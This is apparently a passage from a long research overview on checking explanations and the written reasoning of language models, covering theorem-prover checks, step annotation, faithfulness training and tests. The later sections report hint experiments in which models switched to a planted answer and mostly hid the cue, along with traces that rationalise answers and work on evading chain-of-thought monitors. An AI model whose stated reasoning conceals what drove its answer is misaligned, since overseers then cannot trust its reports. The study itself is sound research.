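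LangPro does well on simple text. On SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs without idioms or complex names, it gets 84 percent of the labels right, with a precision of 94 percent. Abzianidze considers it realistic to obtain proofs for at least 20,000 (about 2 percent) of the more than one million problems in existing datasets. Even 20,000 would be over ten times the size of EntailmentBank. The framework doesn't yet cover counting or comparisons, and it can't represent reasoning from cases to a generalization. Neutral pairs are harder because a neutral label has no proof. When a prover finds neither an entailment nor a contradiction, the pair may be neutral, or the prover may just lack a fact it needs.

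### SLITE: word relations without a proof

SLITE, which Torres-Moreno and colleagues presented in September 2026, keeps the word relations but replaces the proof with a weighted sum. It works in three steps:

1. Extract the nouns and verbs from both sentences, with their modifiers.
2. Use ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts, to sort the items in the hypothesis into four groups: those that are equivalent to or more general than something in the premise, those that are opposite, those that are more specific, and those with no known relation.
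3. Calculate 17 features from these groups and from the similarity of the words, and use their weighted sum to choose a label.

One feature is the share of the premise's words that have a match in the hypothesis. Another is an entailment score that drops to zero if any item is an opposite.

SLITE gets 83 percent of SICK's three-way labels right, whereas always answering "neutral" would get 57 percent. Without the neutral pairs, its accuracy is 96 percent, close to the 98 percent of RoBERTa, a neural network with 355 million parameters. Torres-Moreno and colleagues report that SLITE beats two systems based on logic, which score 77 and 79 percent on the three-way task. They don't give LangPro's result on the same labels, but Abzianidze reports 84 percent, slightly higher than SLITE's score. On two versions of SICK that other researchers relabeled, however, SLITE leads LangPro by about six to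 seven points.

The features are also less readable than the word relations behind them. Only eight come from those relations, and the other nine are measures such as the entropy of the word similarities that remain after SLITE removes certain items. For the premise "There is no man walking outside" and the hypothesis "A man is walking outside", SLITE correctly predicts "contradiction", but the largest contribution comes from an entropy feature rather than one designed to detect negation. The breakdown is faithful because the label comes from this sum, but most readers won't learn from it why the sentences conflict.

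Word relations can miss a contradiction. In another pair, the premise is that a woman in a red dress is putting away an instrument, and the hypothesis is that she is playing one. The correct label is contradiction, but SLITE gives entailment a probability of 99.5 percent. ConceptNet closely associates instruments with playing, and no feature captures that people don't play an instrument while putting it away. The researchers could trace the mistake to particular features, which is an advantage over a neural network, but doing so doesn't supply the missing knowledge. They also report systematic errors with words that imply a negative, such as "almost", "barely" and "stop".

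### Checking a prose explanation by hand

Most explanations are in ordinary prose, and logic can still test whether their conclusions follow. The study by Valentino and colleagues, which found that most gold explanations fail this test, used a method that anyone with some training in logic can apply:

1. Write down the premises and the conclusion. The premises are the given text and the explanation. For a question, the conclusion is the question joined to its answer.
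2. Translate them into logical formulas.
3. Check whether the conclusion follows, and assign the explanation to one of five classes: valid with every premise needed, valid with unnecessary premises, missing a plausible premise, containing a logical error, or having no discernible argument.

One of their examples is a WorldTree question about bean plants. It asks which trait changes in the environment do *not* affect, and the answer is seed type. The explanation has six facts:

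- A plant inherits its seed type.
- Inherited and acquired characteristics are opposites.
- An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
- Plants are organisms.
- Bean plants are plants.
- "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

The formula for the fifth fact is ∀x (beanPlant(x) → plant(x)), which means that every bean plant is a plant. The conclusion is that a change in a bean plant's environment doesn't affect its seed type. We can test the argument by assuming that such a change does affect the seed type. This should lead to a contradiction, but there are two obstacles.

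The third fact, that the environment affects acquired characteristics, doesn't rule out that the environment also affects inherited ones. Valentino and colleagues take it to mean that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, since people often leave out "only" when they mean it.

The facts are also about the environment, while the question is about changes in the environment. The argument therefore needs another premise: if a change in the environment affects a trait, the environment affects that trait. With this premise, the supposition implies that the environment affects seed type, so seed type is acquired. But seed type is inherited, so it is not acquired. This contradiction shows that the supposition is false, and the conclusion follows.

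The researchers therefore classify the explanation as missing a plausible premise. No student would need the added premise spelled out. The more important gap is probably the missing "only", which the researchers supplied by interpretation, because a student might wonder whether the environment can affect inherited traits.

The next table gives the percentage of explanations in each class.

| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
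|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.4 |
| Valid, with unnecessary premises | 26.5 | 7.8 | 31.4 |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
| Logical error | 6.1 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| No discernible argument | 16.3 | 35.3 | 9.8 |
| **All valid explanations** | **38.8** | **25.5** | **62.7** |

The researchers report that each sample had exactly 100 items, but the percentages are not all whole numbers, as they would be with samples of that size. They fit counts out of 49 for WorldTree and 51 for the other two datasets, or multiples of those numbers, so the samples may have been about half as large as reported. The order of the datasets seems reliable, but small differences in the table mean little.

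e-SNLI does best partly because its explanations often repeat the conclusion. In one pair, four people are bandaging a head wound, and the hypothesis is that people are bandaging an injured head. The explanation is "People are bandaging an injured head wound." The argument is valid, since a statement always follows from itself, but it tells the reader nothing new.

QASC does worst. One question asks what plants require for reproduction, and the answer is animals. The explanation is that plants require seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds. It doesn't follow that plants require animals, because wind can disperse seeds too. In another explanation, chordates (animals that have a supporting rod along the back at some stage of life) are classed as vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system. But a shared trait doesn't place one group inside another; cats and dogs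 both have fur, and cats aren't dogs. The gold answer is also wrong, since vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates, so the failed proof was a sign of a bad question.

Even a valid explanation may not show why the other options are wrong. Valentino and colleagues also counted explanations that give no reason to prefer the correct answer over another plausible option, and found 26.5 percent in WorldTree and 49.0 percent in QASC. The question about plant reproduction, for example, also offers energy, nutrients and sunlight, all of which plants arguably require. A program generated many of QASC's wrong options to make the questions harder for language models, which probably explains why some of those options are defensible.

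### Automating the check

Translating explanations by hand takes time and training. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated the process with a system called Explanation-Refiner, which also rewrites explanations that fail. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, then improved it. Both systems combine a language model with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs. The newer one works like this:

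1. **Translate.** The language model analyzes the grammar of each sentence and turns it into a formula. The sentences of the explanation become axioms, the premise becomes an assumption, and the hypothesis becomes the statement to prove.
2. **Repair.** Isabelle reports missing brackets and similar errors, and the language model corrects them. The system also looks for misused quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") and for axioms that contradict each other.
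3. **Attempt a proof.** Isabelle calls several automatic provers. If one succeeds, the explanation counts as valid, and the system drops any sentence that the proof didn't use.
4. **Find the failed step.** Otherwise, the language model writes a proof in small steps, and the provers try each one.
5. **Rewrite.** The language model receives the step that failed, changes the explanation and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

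*PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), which presents a more general toolkit from the same research group, includes a short example. The premise is that an infant is crying in a crib, and the hypothesis is that a baby is unhappy. The first explanation is that a crying infant can be assumed to be unhappy. The proof fails because nothing connects "infant" with "baby". In the next round, the language model adds "An infant is a type of baby", and the proof succeeds.

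The table compares the two refiners on 100 human explanations from each dataset, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model in both.

| Explanations that passed | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, before rewriting | 25% | 4% | 3% |
| Earlier system, after rewriting | 69% | 38% | 31% |
| Newer system, before rewriting | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| Newer system, after rewriting | 95% | 90% | 73% |

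When the feedback to GPT-4o showed only whether the proof had succeeded, and not which step had failed, its final rate on WorldTree fell from 56 to 17 percent.

The acceptance rates before rewriting are a poor measure of how valid the original explanations were. Both systems started with the same human explanations, yet the newer one accepted more of them, so the difference must come from the translation or the search for a proof. Valentino and colleagues judged 38.8 percent of WorldTree explanations valid by hand, while the newer system initially accepted 7 percent. The two samples may not be identical, and people read more charitably, but a gap this large suggests that the automatic check rejects many explanations a logician would accept, so a failed proof is weak evidence that an explanation is invalid.

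The final rates are for new explanations, not the ones in the datasets. They show that a language model can usually produce an explanation that passes the prover, but this is useful only if the explanation is also true and informative.

### What a proof certifies

A proof certifies that one formula follows from others. This is a firmer guarantee than a score from a person or a model, but it covers only the validity of the inference between the formulas. A proof also does not show how a model reached its answer, since these systems have the conclusion from the start.

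**The axioms may be false.** One rewritten explanation stated that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are tetrapods. Such errors seem rare on school-level material. In the 2024 study, people found false statements in about 2 percent of the rewritten QASC explanations, probably one each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none in the other two datasets. Some explanations passed by merely rephrasing the premise and hypothesis, most often in WorldTree.

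**The axioms may contradict each other.** In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If an explanation stated that all birds fly and that penguins are birds that don't fly, the prover could prove any hypothesis from a premise about a penguin. To catch this, the newer system tries to prove "false" instead of the hypothesis. If it succeeds, there is a contradiction, but the provers may also fail to find an existing contradiction in time.

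**The formulas may not mean what the sentences mean.** In one e-SNLI pair, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that people are outside. The explanation is "A man and woman are at the park", which the system translated as:

∃x y z. Man x ∧ Woman y ∧ Park z ∧ At x z ∧ At y z

This means only that some man and some woman are at some park, not that the couple on the bench are. The proof failed because the system lacked further facts. But if the next version added that men are people and that anyone at a park is outside, the conclusion would follow from the explanation alone, even if the premise described a couple in their kitchen. It is therefore worth checking whether a proof uses the premise.

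The prover can't detect mistakes of this kind, as one of the 2025 experiments shows. Removing the quantifier check raised the share of QASC explanations that passed from 90 to 93 percent, but the researchers found quantifier errors in 35 percent of the translations they sampled. A version that kept the check but lacked the syntax repair had such errors in 15 percent, so the pass rate alone would not have shown that the check was useful.

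The same paper measures the "faithfulness" of translations, meaning how well a formula preserves the meaning of a sentence. A program turns each formula back into words, and the score is how similar the result is to the original. The newer system averages 0.79 on e-SNLI, 0.78 on QASC and 0.60 on WorldTree, up from 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42. The measure is fairly crude. For "The boy is inside of the building", a good formula scored 0.93, while one that left out what the boy was inside still scored 0.81.

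Translation into logic has become a research topic of its own, and *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) and *FOL-Proof* (2026) both cover how to verify it. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, study it in mathematics, where a formula can be well formed and provable but state a different theorem from the original. In their method, a language model lists statements that should follow from the original sentence and others that should not, and a prover checks whether the same is true of the formula. This caught 89.6 percent of the wrong translations in their benchmark and rejected 3 percent of the good ones, while a language model acting as judge caught 63.3 percent of the wrong ones.

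The idea should carry over to prose. For example, if a formula for "some birds cannot fly" implies that sparrows cannot fly, the formula misrepresents the sentence. But everyday sentences will probably be harder than mathematical ones, because mathematical terms have exact definitions.

### Whether an explanation has to be complete

Explanations normally leave out what the reader already knows, so a strict logical test is arguably the wrong standard for them. The RDTE protocol for entailment trees is a compromise that penalizes a missing fact less if a ten-year-old could supply it.

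Making an explanation complete can even make it worse. The explanation that a race track is not usually in someone's yard fails the strict test because of the word "usually". Removing that word makes the proof valid but the axiom false. Most everyday knowledge consists of generalizations with exceptions, so a system that rewrites explanations until they pass may overstate them. The claim about tetrapods may have arisen this way.

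Validity is also easy to obtain, because any explanation becomes valid if one adds the premise "if all this is true, then so is the conclusion". PEIRCE therefore supplements the prover with measures of plausibility. In one example, a cat chases a bird, and GPT-4o argues for two possible effects. One argument is that the bird senses a threat and flies away, and the other is that it is distracted from looking for food, comes across a worm and catches it. Either argument could be made valid, but the worm argument introduces more new ideas (9 against 6), has weaker links between its steps and contains more hedging. By these measures, the sensible answer is the more plausible one here, but the researchers tried them on only 20 questions.

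Abzianidze defends the strict standard and sees no reason to lower it because people are known to be bad at some valid forms of inference, such as arguing from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". This is a good reason not to reject a proof because people find it hard, but it doesn't justify rejecting an explanation that people rightly find sufficient.

The strict test seems most useful for finding unstated assumptions. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, language models often answered "entailment" where a logical solver answered "neutral", because the formulas lacked an assumption needed to connect the premise to the conclusion. The models supplied such assumptions themselves, which made them more accurate overall, but the premises didn't support those assumptions. The study found that translating text into formulas was the main bottleneck, and that even with explicit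 instructions the models did not reliably identify the few assumptions an argument needed.

In law, the unstated assumption may be what the two sides dispute, so "neutral" can be the more helpful answer. For an ordinary reader, it is sensible to let the prover find every assumption but show only those someone might doubt. In the bean-plant explanation, that means adding that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics and leaving out the premise about changes in the environment.

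## Checking a model's written reasoning

A reasoning trace usually mixes facts from documents, facts from memory, arithmetic and inference. Anyone with the documents can read the trace and check whether it is a good argument for the answer, but reading alone won't establish whether the model reached the answer that way. Checking the argument first makes sense because it takes less work.

### Marking up a trace by hand

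*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-hop question about the play *Candida*. The question is which political party in the playwright's country was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that seven people can form. The options are Fine Gael (the correct answer), the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin.

Suppose that a model receives three short documents. The documents and the trace below are invented, but the facts in the documents are true.

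- A: *Candida* is a comedy by Bernard Shaw.
- B: Bernard Shaw was born in Dublin and won the Nobel Prize in Literature.
- C: Fine Gael is an Irish political party that dates from 1933.

The verdicts in the table follow the method of Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*.

| Step in the trace | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*. | Fact | A supports it |
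| 2. Shaw won a Nobel Prize. | Fact | B supports it, but it is irrelevant |
| 3. Shaw was born in Dublin and was an Irish citizen. | Fact | B supports only the birthplace |
| 4. Seven people can form 7 × 6 × 5 ÷ 6 = 35 committees of three. | Inference | Correct |
| 5. Thirty-five years before 1968 was 1935. | Inference | Wrong (it was 1933) |
| 6. Fine Gael dates from 1935. | Fact | C contradicts it |
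| 7. So the answer is Fine Gael. | Inference | No verdict, because step 5 is wrong |

The answer is correct only because the mistakes in steps 5 and 6 cancel out, so this trace would get full marks if only its answer were scored.

In Jacovi and colleagues' method, an annotator decides whether each step of a reasoning trace is relevant, then whether it states a fact, draws an inference or does both. An irrelevant step doesn't count against the trace. The annotator compares facts with the documents, and checks inferences against the question and the earlier steps. When checking an inference, the annotator assumes the facts are true, so that a factual error isn't also counted as an error of inference. In one example, a trace gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct.

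Step 3 shows why partial support needs a separate verdict. Shaw's birth in Dublin doesn't settle his citizenship, because Ireland was part of the United Kingdom when he was born in 1856, but most readers would accept that a man from Dublin was Irish.

### What annotators found in real traces

REVEAL, a dataset by Jacovi and colleagues, contains verdicts on 3,360 steps from 1,002 reasoning traces. Three older models, including GPT-3, generated the traces to answer questions from four datasets, among them MuSiQue and StrategyQA. Five annotators judged each step and gave a written reason. They judged facts and inferences in separate tasks, because it is hard to concentrate on both at once.

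In the traces, 87.5 percent of the inferences were correct. Annotators also compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, which fully supported only 43.8 percent of these steps. Of the 1,002 traces, 200 had full support for every fact and no incorrect inferences.

A step without support can still be true. The researchers examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. Sometimes the search had returned the wrong paragraphs, and sometimes the reader needed one more piece of knowledge, such as what "ACM" stands for. It is therefore best to treat "unsupported" as a reason to look further.

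Even with detailed instructions, the annotators agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences). The researchers put 18 percent of the collected traces into a separate set because each had at least one step that no three of the five annotators labeled the same way.

They also tested automatic checkers. Models did much better when they judged each step separately and combined the verdicts than when they judged the whole trace at once. Out of 100, PaLM 2 scored 76 with separate verdicts and 62 without, and GPT-3 scored 72 and 36. A comparatively small model trained on entailment was the best at checking facts but the worst at judging inferences. These checkers are old, and newer ones should do better at both tasks. Still, the results are a good reason not to simply ask a model whether a trace is correct.

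### Checking while the model writes

A checker can also review each step as the model writes it, before an error misleads later steps. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had a model write one step at a time, each stating a single relation between two things. A second model compared each step with the passages and explained any fault it found so that the first model could try again.

On questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters had an average accuracy 8.8 points higher with this method than with the best alternative. Accuracy was lower when the models checked their own steps (75.2 percent) than when there was no checking (76.7 percent).

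The comparison somewhat favors the separate checker because Kwon and colleagues trained it on about 11,500 examples built from the same three datasets, while the models that checked themselves had no such training. The researchers also tested only on questions for which a program could find a fully supported path to the answer. The program found no such path for 14 percent of MuSiQue's validation questions, so some of the dataset's gold explanations may have gaps too.

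### Where long chains break

Omanic helps identify the steps most likely to fail. It has 967 four-hop questions, each split into four sub-questions with their own answers. Human reviewers spent about 300 hours checking and correcting them. The *Candida* question is split into finding the author, his country, the number of committees, and the Irish party that dates from 35 years before 1968.

The table gives the percentage of correct multiple-choice answers. The models reasoned in writing except in the last column.

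| Model | Sub-questions 1 to 3 | Sub-question 4 | Whole question | Whole question, no written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93–96 | 80 | 71 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93–96 | 80 | 73 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92–96 | 78 | 73 | 45 |

Models do worst on the last sub-question, and their earlier mistakes explain only a little of this. Without written reasoning, they got 33 percent of the last sub-questions wrong when they built on their own earlier answers, and about 28 percent wrong when they were given the correct ones. Part of the difficulty probably comes from how the questions are written. The last sub-question about *Candida*, for example, takes two steps, finding a founding date and then subtracting.

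Gu and colleagues scored answers to sub-questions, not the steps a model wrote when answering the whole question. A checker can therefore use Omanic to decide where to look first, but still has to mark each trace.

### Training models to write grounded traces

Training that rewards only correct answers also rewards answers that are correct by luck, as in the trace about Fine Gael. Two studies from 2026 tried to fix this by rewarding the reasoning steps as well.

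*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on questions whose necessary evidence was known. A verifier judged whether each step in a reasoning trace relied only on that evidence. If a trace did better than the model's other attempts at the same question, training reinforced only its supported steps. If it did worse, training discouraged only its unsupported steps.

They also wanted the model to decline questions it couldn't answer. A correct response therefore earns a reward equal to the model's initial rate of wrong answers, a wrong answer costs its initial rate of correct ones, and declining an answerable question earns nothing. For example, Llama 3.1 8B initially got 54.1 percent of the MuSiQue questions right and 32.8 percent wrong. At those rates, answering with a probability *p* of being right pays only if

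0.328 × *p* > 0.541 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above about 62 percent.

The next table gives average results on three multi-hop datasets. Some questions lacked a necessary passage, and declining to answer them counted as correct. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the two reported rates.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
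| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards for answers only | 80.7 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rewards for answers only | 82.8 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FaithRL | 82.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

FaithRL improved Llama's accuracy and reduced its wrong answers. It also reduced Qwen's wrong answers, but almost entirely because Qwen declined questions it should have answered. Avoiding wrong answers this way may be worthwhile in medicine or law, but it doesn't mean the model reasons better.

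During training with FaithRL, the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent, while training on answers alone produced no meaningful improvement. FaithRL rewards such steps, so a rise was to be expected. When Gui and colleagues used the step check without the new reward for answers, Qwen's accuracy fell to 77.8 percent. One possible reason is that a step that correctly rules out a misleading passage relies on something other than the necessary evidence, and so may lose credit.

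Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, studied reasoning after retrieval, when the system has already found its passages. Their method, CRAFT, trains a model to write a plan, a list of the passages it will use, its reasoning and an answer. A judge model then answers four yes/no questions, which would serve equally well for marking a trace by hand:

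- Does the reasoning follow the plan?
- Does it cite only the listed passages?
- Does the answer follow from the reasoning?
- Do the cited passages support the claims?

The model also earned rewards for the right format, passages and answer. With 7 billion parameters, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 35.8 to 53.1 percent on MuSiQue, from 56.5 to 64.1 on HotpotQA and from 57.9 to 78.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The judge also accepted a larger share of its traces on all three datasets, for example 83.9 percent on MuSiQue, up from 58.5.

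Training for grounded traces didn't reduce accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the simpler rewards. Without the judge's reward, accuracy and the share of accepted traces were both only about two points lower on average. The same judge also scored the final results, which could have biased them, but its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 93 percent of 500 traces.

Both studies use the word "faithfulness" for what they improve, but they mainly measure grounding and consistency. Gui and colleagues count a trace as faithful if it uses exactly the necessary evidence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explicitly say that they do not claim to recover the model's hidden computation. A model could produce the answer, Fine Gael, from what it memorized in training, then write a trace that passes every check described so far.

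### Inserting a word

Finding out how a model reached its answer takes an experiment. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties that such an experiment might test. Written reasoning has *causal faithfulness* if the answer depends on it, and *explanatory faithfulness* if it correctly describes how the model decided. An explanation written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

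The insertion test, from Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, is about description. It works like this:

1. Insert a word into the input.
2. See whether the model's answer changes.
3. If it does, see whether the new explanation mentions the word.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labels the pair neutral. Changing "suit" to "blue suit" changes the label to contradiction, which is reasonable. But the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person," which has nothing to do with the color.

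The 2023 study tested versions of T5, a small language model. For the worst model on each dataset, the researchers found a word that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation for 37 percent of e-SNLI pairs and 59 percent of CoS-E questions. They tried many words on each example, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary explanations fail.

A companion test turns the explanation into a new input. One model labeled a pair neutral because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given "People are talking" as a premise and "They are having a chat" as a hypothesis, the same model predicted entailment, so its stated reason didn't lead to the neutral label.

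An insertion test can show that an explanation left out something that mattered, but not that an explanation is complete, because the test covers only the inserted word. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that the new word might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. They argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway, because inserting it changed the answer. That seems right if the reader wants to know what would change the answer.

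Later models still often fail the test. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, ran it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When an inserted adjective or adverb changed the answer, the explanation failed to mention that word in 22 to 60 percent of cases on e-SNLI and 42 to 53 percent on ECQA, depending on the model.

They then gave each model a list of the five input words that had most influenced its answer, according to its attention weights, and had it revise its explanation. After three rounds, the average failure rate on three datasets had fallen from 54.8 to 36.0 percent. When the model wrote the list itself, the rate fell almost as far, to 37.2 percent. These results are encouraging, but the test checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, and the revision encourages the model to add important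 words. The revised explanations were also longer, so any given word was more likely to appear in them.

Siegel and colleagues point out that if a test counts only mentions of words that changed the model's answer, an explanation that repeats the whole input gets a perfect score. They therefore also count mentions of words that did not change the answer. If a model's explanations mention 60 percent of the words that changed its answer and 10 percent of those that didn't, the mentions carry information about which words affected the answer. An explanation that repeats the whole input mentions 100 percent of both, so its mentions don't help distinguish them.

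They applied this idea to 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using e-SNLI, ECQA and a third dataset of commonsense judgements. Larger and more accurate models were more faithful on every measure, but even the largest could fail. Qwen2.5 72B was given the premise that an older man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and it gave a 99.8 percent probability that the hypothesis "An older man is outdoors" was neutral. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model switched to entailment with 93.8 percent probability. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but the original premise also said that the man was sweeping.

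Siegel and colleagues warn against assuming that the trend holds when a model's true reason for its answer would be unacceptable. In commonsense tasks, the true reason is usually acceptable, so a faithful explanation usually sounds good too.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) instead had ten models edit inputs from e-SNLI and movie reviews just enough to change their own answers. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Asking models to name the important words first made their edits more like human highlights, and so more convincing, but also less likely to change the answer, and so less faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a similar edit on the explanation instead of the input.

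Success here is weaker evidence than it appears, because a capable model can write a contradiction without being able to identify what led to its first label. If it had relied only on the word "sleeping", it could still change its label by rewriting the whole hypothesis, and the edit would not expose the shortcut. Kalyvas and colleagues caution that these edits do not give direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

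### Planting a hint

The hint test uses a cue that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A), and the models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions. When the prompt instead suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The written reasoning gave reasons for the wrong option and almost never mentioned the cue.

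Researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favored one option. When the models switched to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

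For the *Candida* question, the hint might be a note that a historian thinks the answer is Fianna Fáil. A model that follows the note has to make its trace fit that answer, perhaps by giving the party's founding date as 1933 instead of 1926. Someone checking the steps could catch the false date but wouldn't learn that the note caused it. Learning that requires running the question again without the note.

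If the answer depends on the hint but the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. This is stronger evidence than an unmentioned adjective, because a hint clearly points to a particular answer and the model's answer shifts toward it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary questions, which contain no hint. A model that omits an embarrassing hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately.

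### Cutting off or altering the trace

Neither of these tests shows whether the answer depends on the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces off early, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing or altered steps. The results varied by task. Having the trace changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems.

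We can easily test a correct trace for the *Candida* question this way by changing the number of committees from 35 to 42 and letting the model continue. Forty-two years before 1968 was 1926, the year Fianna Fáil began, so a model that follows its trace should now choose Fianna Fáil. If it still chooses Fine Gael, it may have ignored the trace or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Only reading the rest of the new trace can help distinguish these two explanations.

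If the answer does change, it depends on the text of the trace. That still doesn't mean that the trace contains everything that mattered. (The Behavioral Necessity Rate, by contrast, removes evidence from the input rather than steps from the trace.)

For newer models, leaving out the trace altogether gives a rough version of this test. On Omanic, GPT-5.4 answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly with written steps and 49.2 percent without. Of the questions it answered correctly with written steps, it therefore missed at least 30 percent without them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues similarly compared a model trained to give only answers with one trained to write full traces. The answer-only model scored 18 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 3 points lower on MuSiQue. The written steps were apparently unnecessary for most of the MuSiQue questions the model could answer.

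### Multi-hop reasoning inside the model

If a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, it must combine the facts internally. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state for every word or part of a word. Previous studies of two-hop questions found that the intermediate answer tends to appear in earlier layers than the final answer. For "In which country was the author of *Candida* born?", a model would identify Shaw first and Ireland later. In some of these studies, copying states from later layers back into earlier ones helped models answer, which suggests that the intermediate answer affects the result and sometimes appears too late.

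In January 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues reported in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order breaks down in longer chains. They tested two small, older models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with two to four hops, and looked at those where the model had answered both the whole question and each hop correctly. To see what an internal state contained, they copied it into a different prompt and had the model put it into words.

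The table shows the average layer at which each answer first became readable in Llama 3. The researchers read the intermediate answer from the state at the name the question starts from, and the final answer from the state at the end of the question.

| Questions | First intermediate answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |

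With two hops, the answers become readable in the expected order, but with four, the final answer becomes readable before the first intermediate one. The researchers suggest that early layers retrieve many facts related to the question at once, including possible answers, and that later layers select among them.

This method can produce the right name by chance, especially in early layers, but the order for four-hop questions in Llama 3 held when the researchers filtered out doubtful outputs. A common answer, such as the name of a continent, might also become readable early without any reasoning. Even when a fact is readable, the model may not use it. Disrupting some internal states lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is better evidence of use but doesn't establish a full path from question to answer.

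The finding undermines the assumption that a neat sequence of written steps must mirror a similar sequence inside the model. For example, a model may already lean towards the answer "Fine Gael" when it starts to write about Shaw. But the finding is about answers without written steps, so it doesn't show that traces are wrong. Once a model writes "Bernard Shaw", the name becomes part of the text it reads for the next step.

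The same data also show that unwritten reasoning can be unreliable. Even when Llama 3 knew every fact a question needed, it answered correctly only 48 percent of the time (59 percent for two-hop questions and 41 percent for four-hop questions).

### How much a trace can tell

One view is that a trace is an argument for the answer and may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. The hint and insertion tests support this view, at least for the causes they introduce, and the "greyish building" example shows that larger models leave things out too.

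The opposing view is that reading a trace should be informative on hard problems, because if a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps must carry information it needs. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The large gains from written reasoning on Omanic support the idea that the steps carry needed information, but they also show that writing helps a model combine facts without supplying missing ones. Written steps raised accuracy on the whole question by about 22 points when a model could answer all four sub-questions, but made no difference when it got three of the four wrong.

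Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text may not mean what it appears to mean, as with the selector that signaled a beer's rating with the word "very". A trace can also contain every necessary calculation but omit the hint that decided between two options. Still, if the model needs the trace, the trace is likely to contain part of the real reasoning, which is much more than an explanation written afterwards can offer.

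A more basic objection is that none of these tests measures faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, note that the usual tests change the input and judge the explanation by how the prediction changes. Such tests compare some of a model's outputs with others, so they measure self-consistency. A model could be perfectly consistent and still work in a way its explanations don't describe.

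The objection is correct when a model passes a test, but it is weaker when the model fails. If adding "greyish" reverses the answer and the explanation attributes the answer only to the sweeping, then the explanation has omitted something that made a difference, whatever happened inside the model. The tests can therefore show that a trace is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. Looking inside the model might eventually do better, but so far it has recovered only scattered names from small models, nothing close to a complete line of reasoning to compare with a trace.

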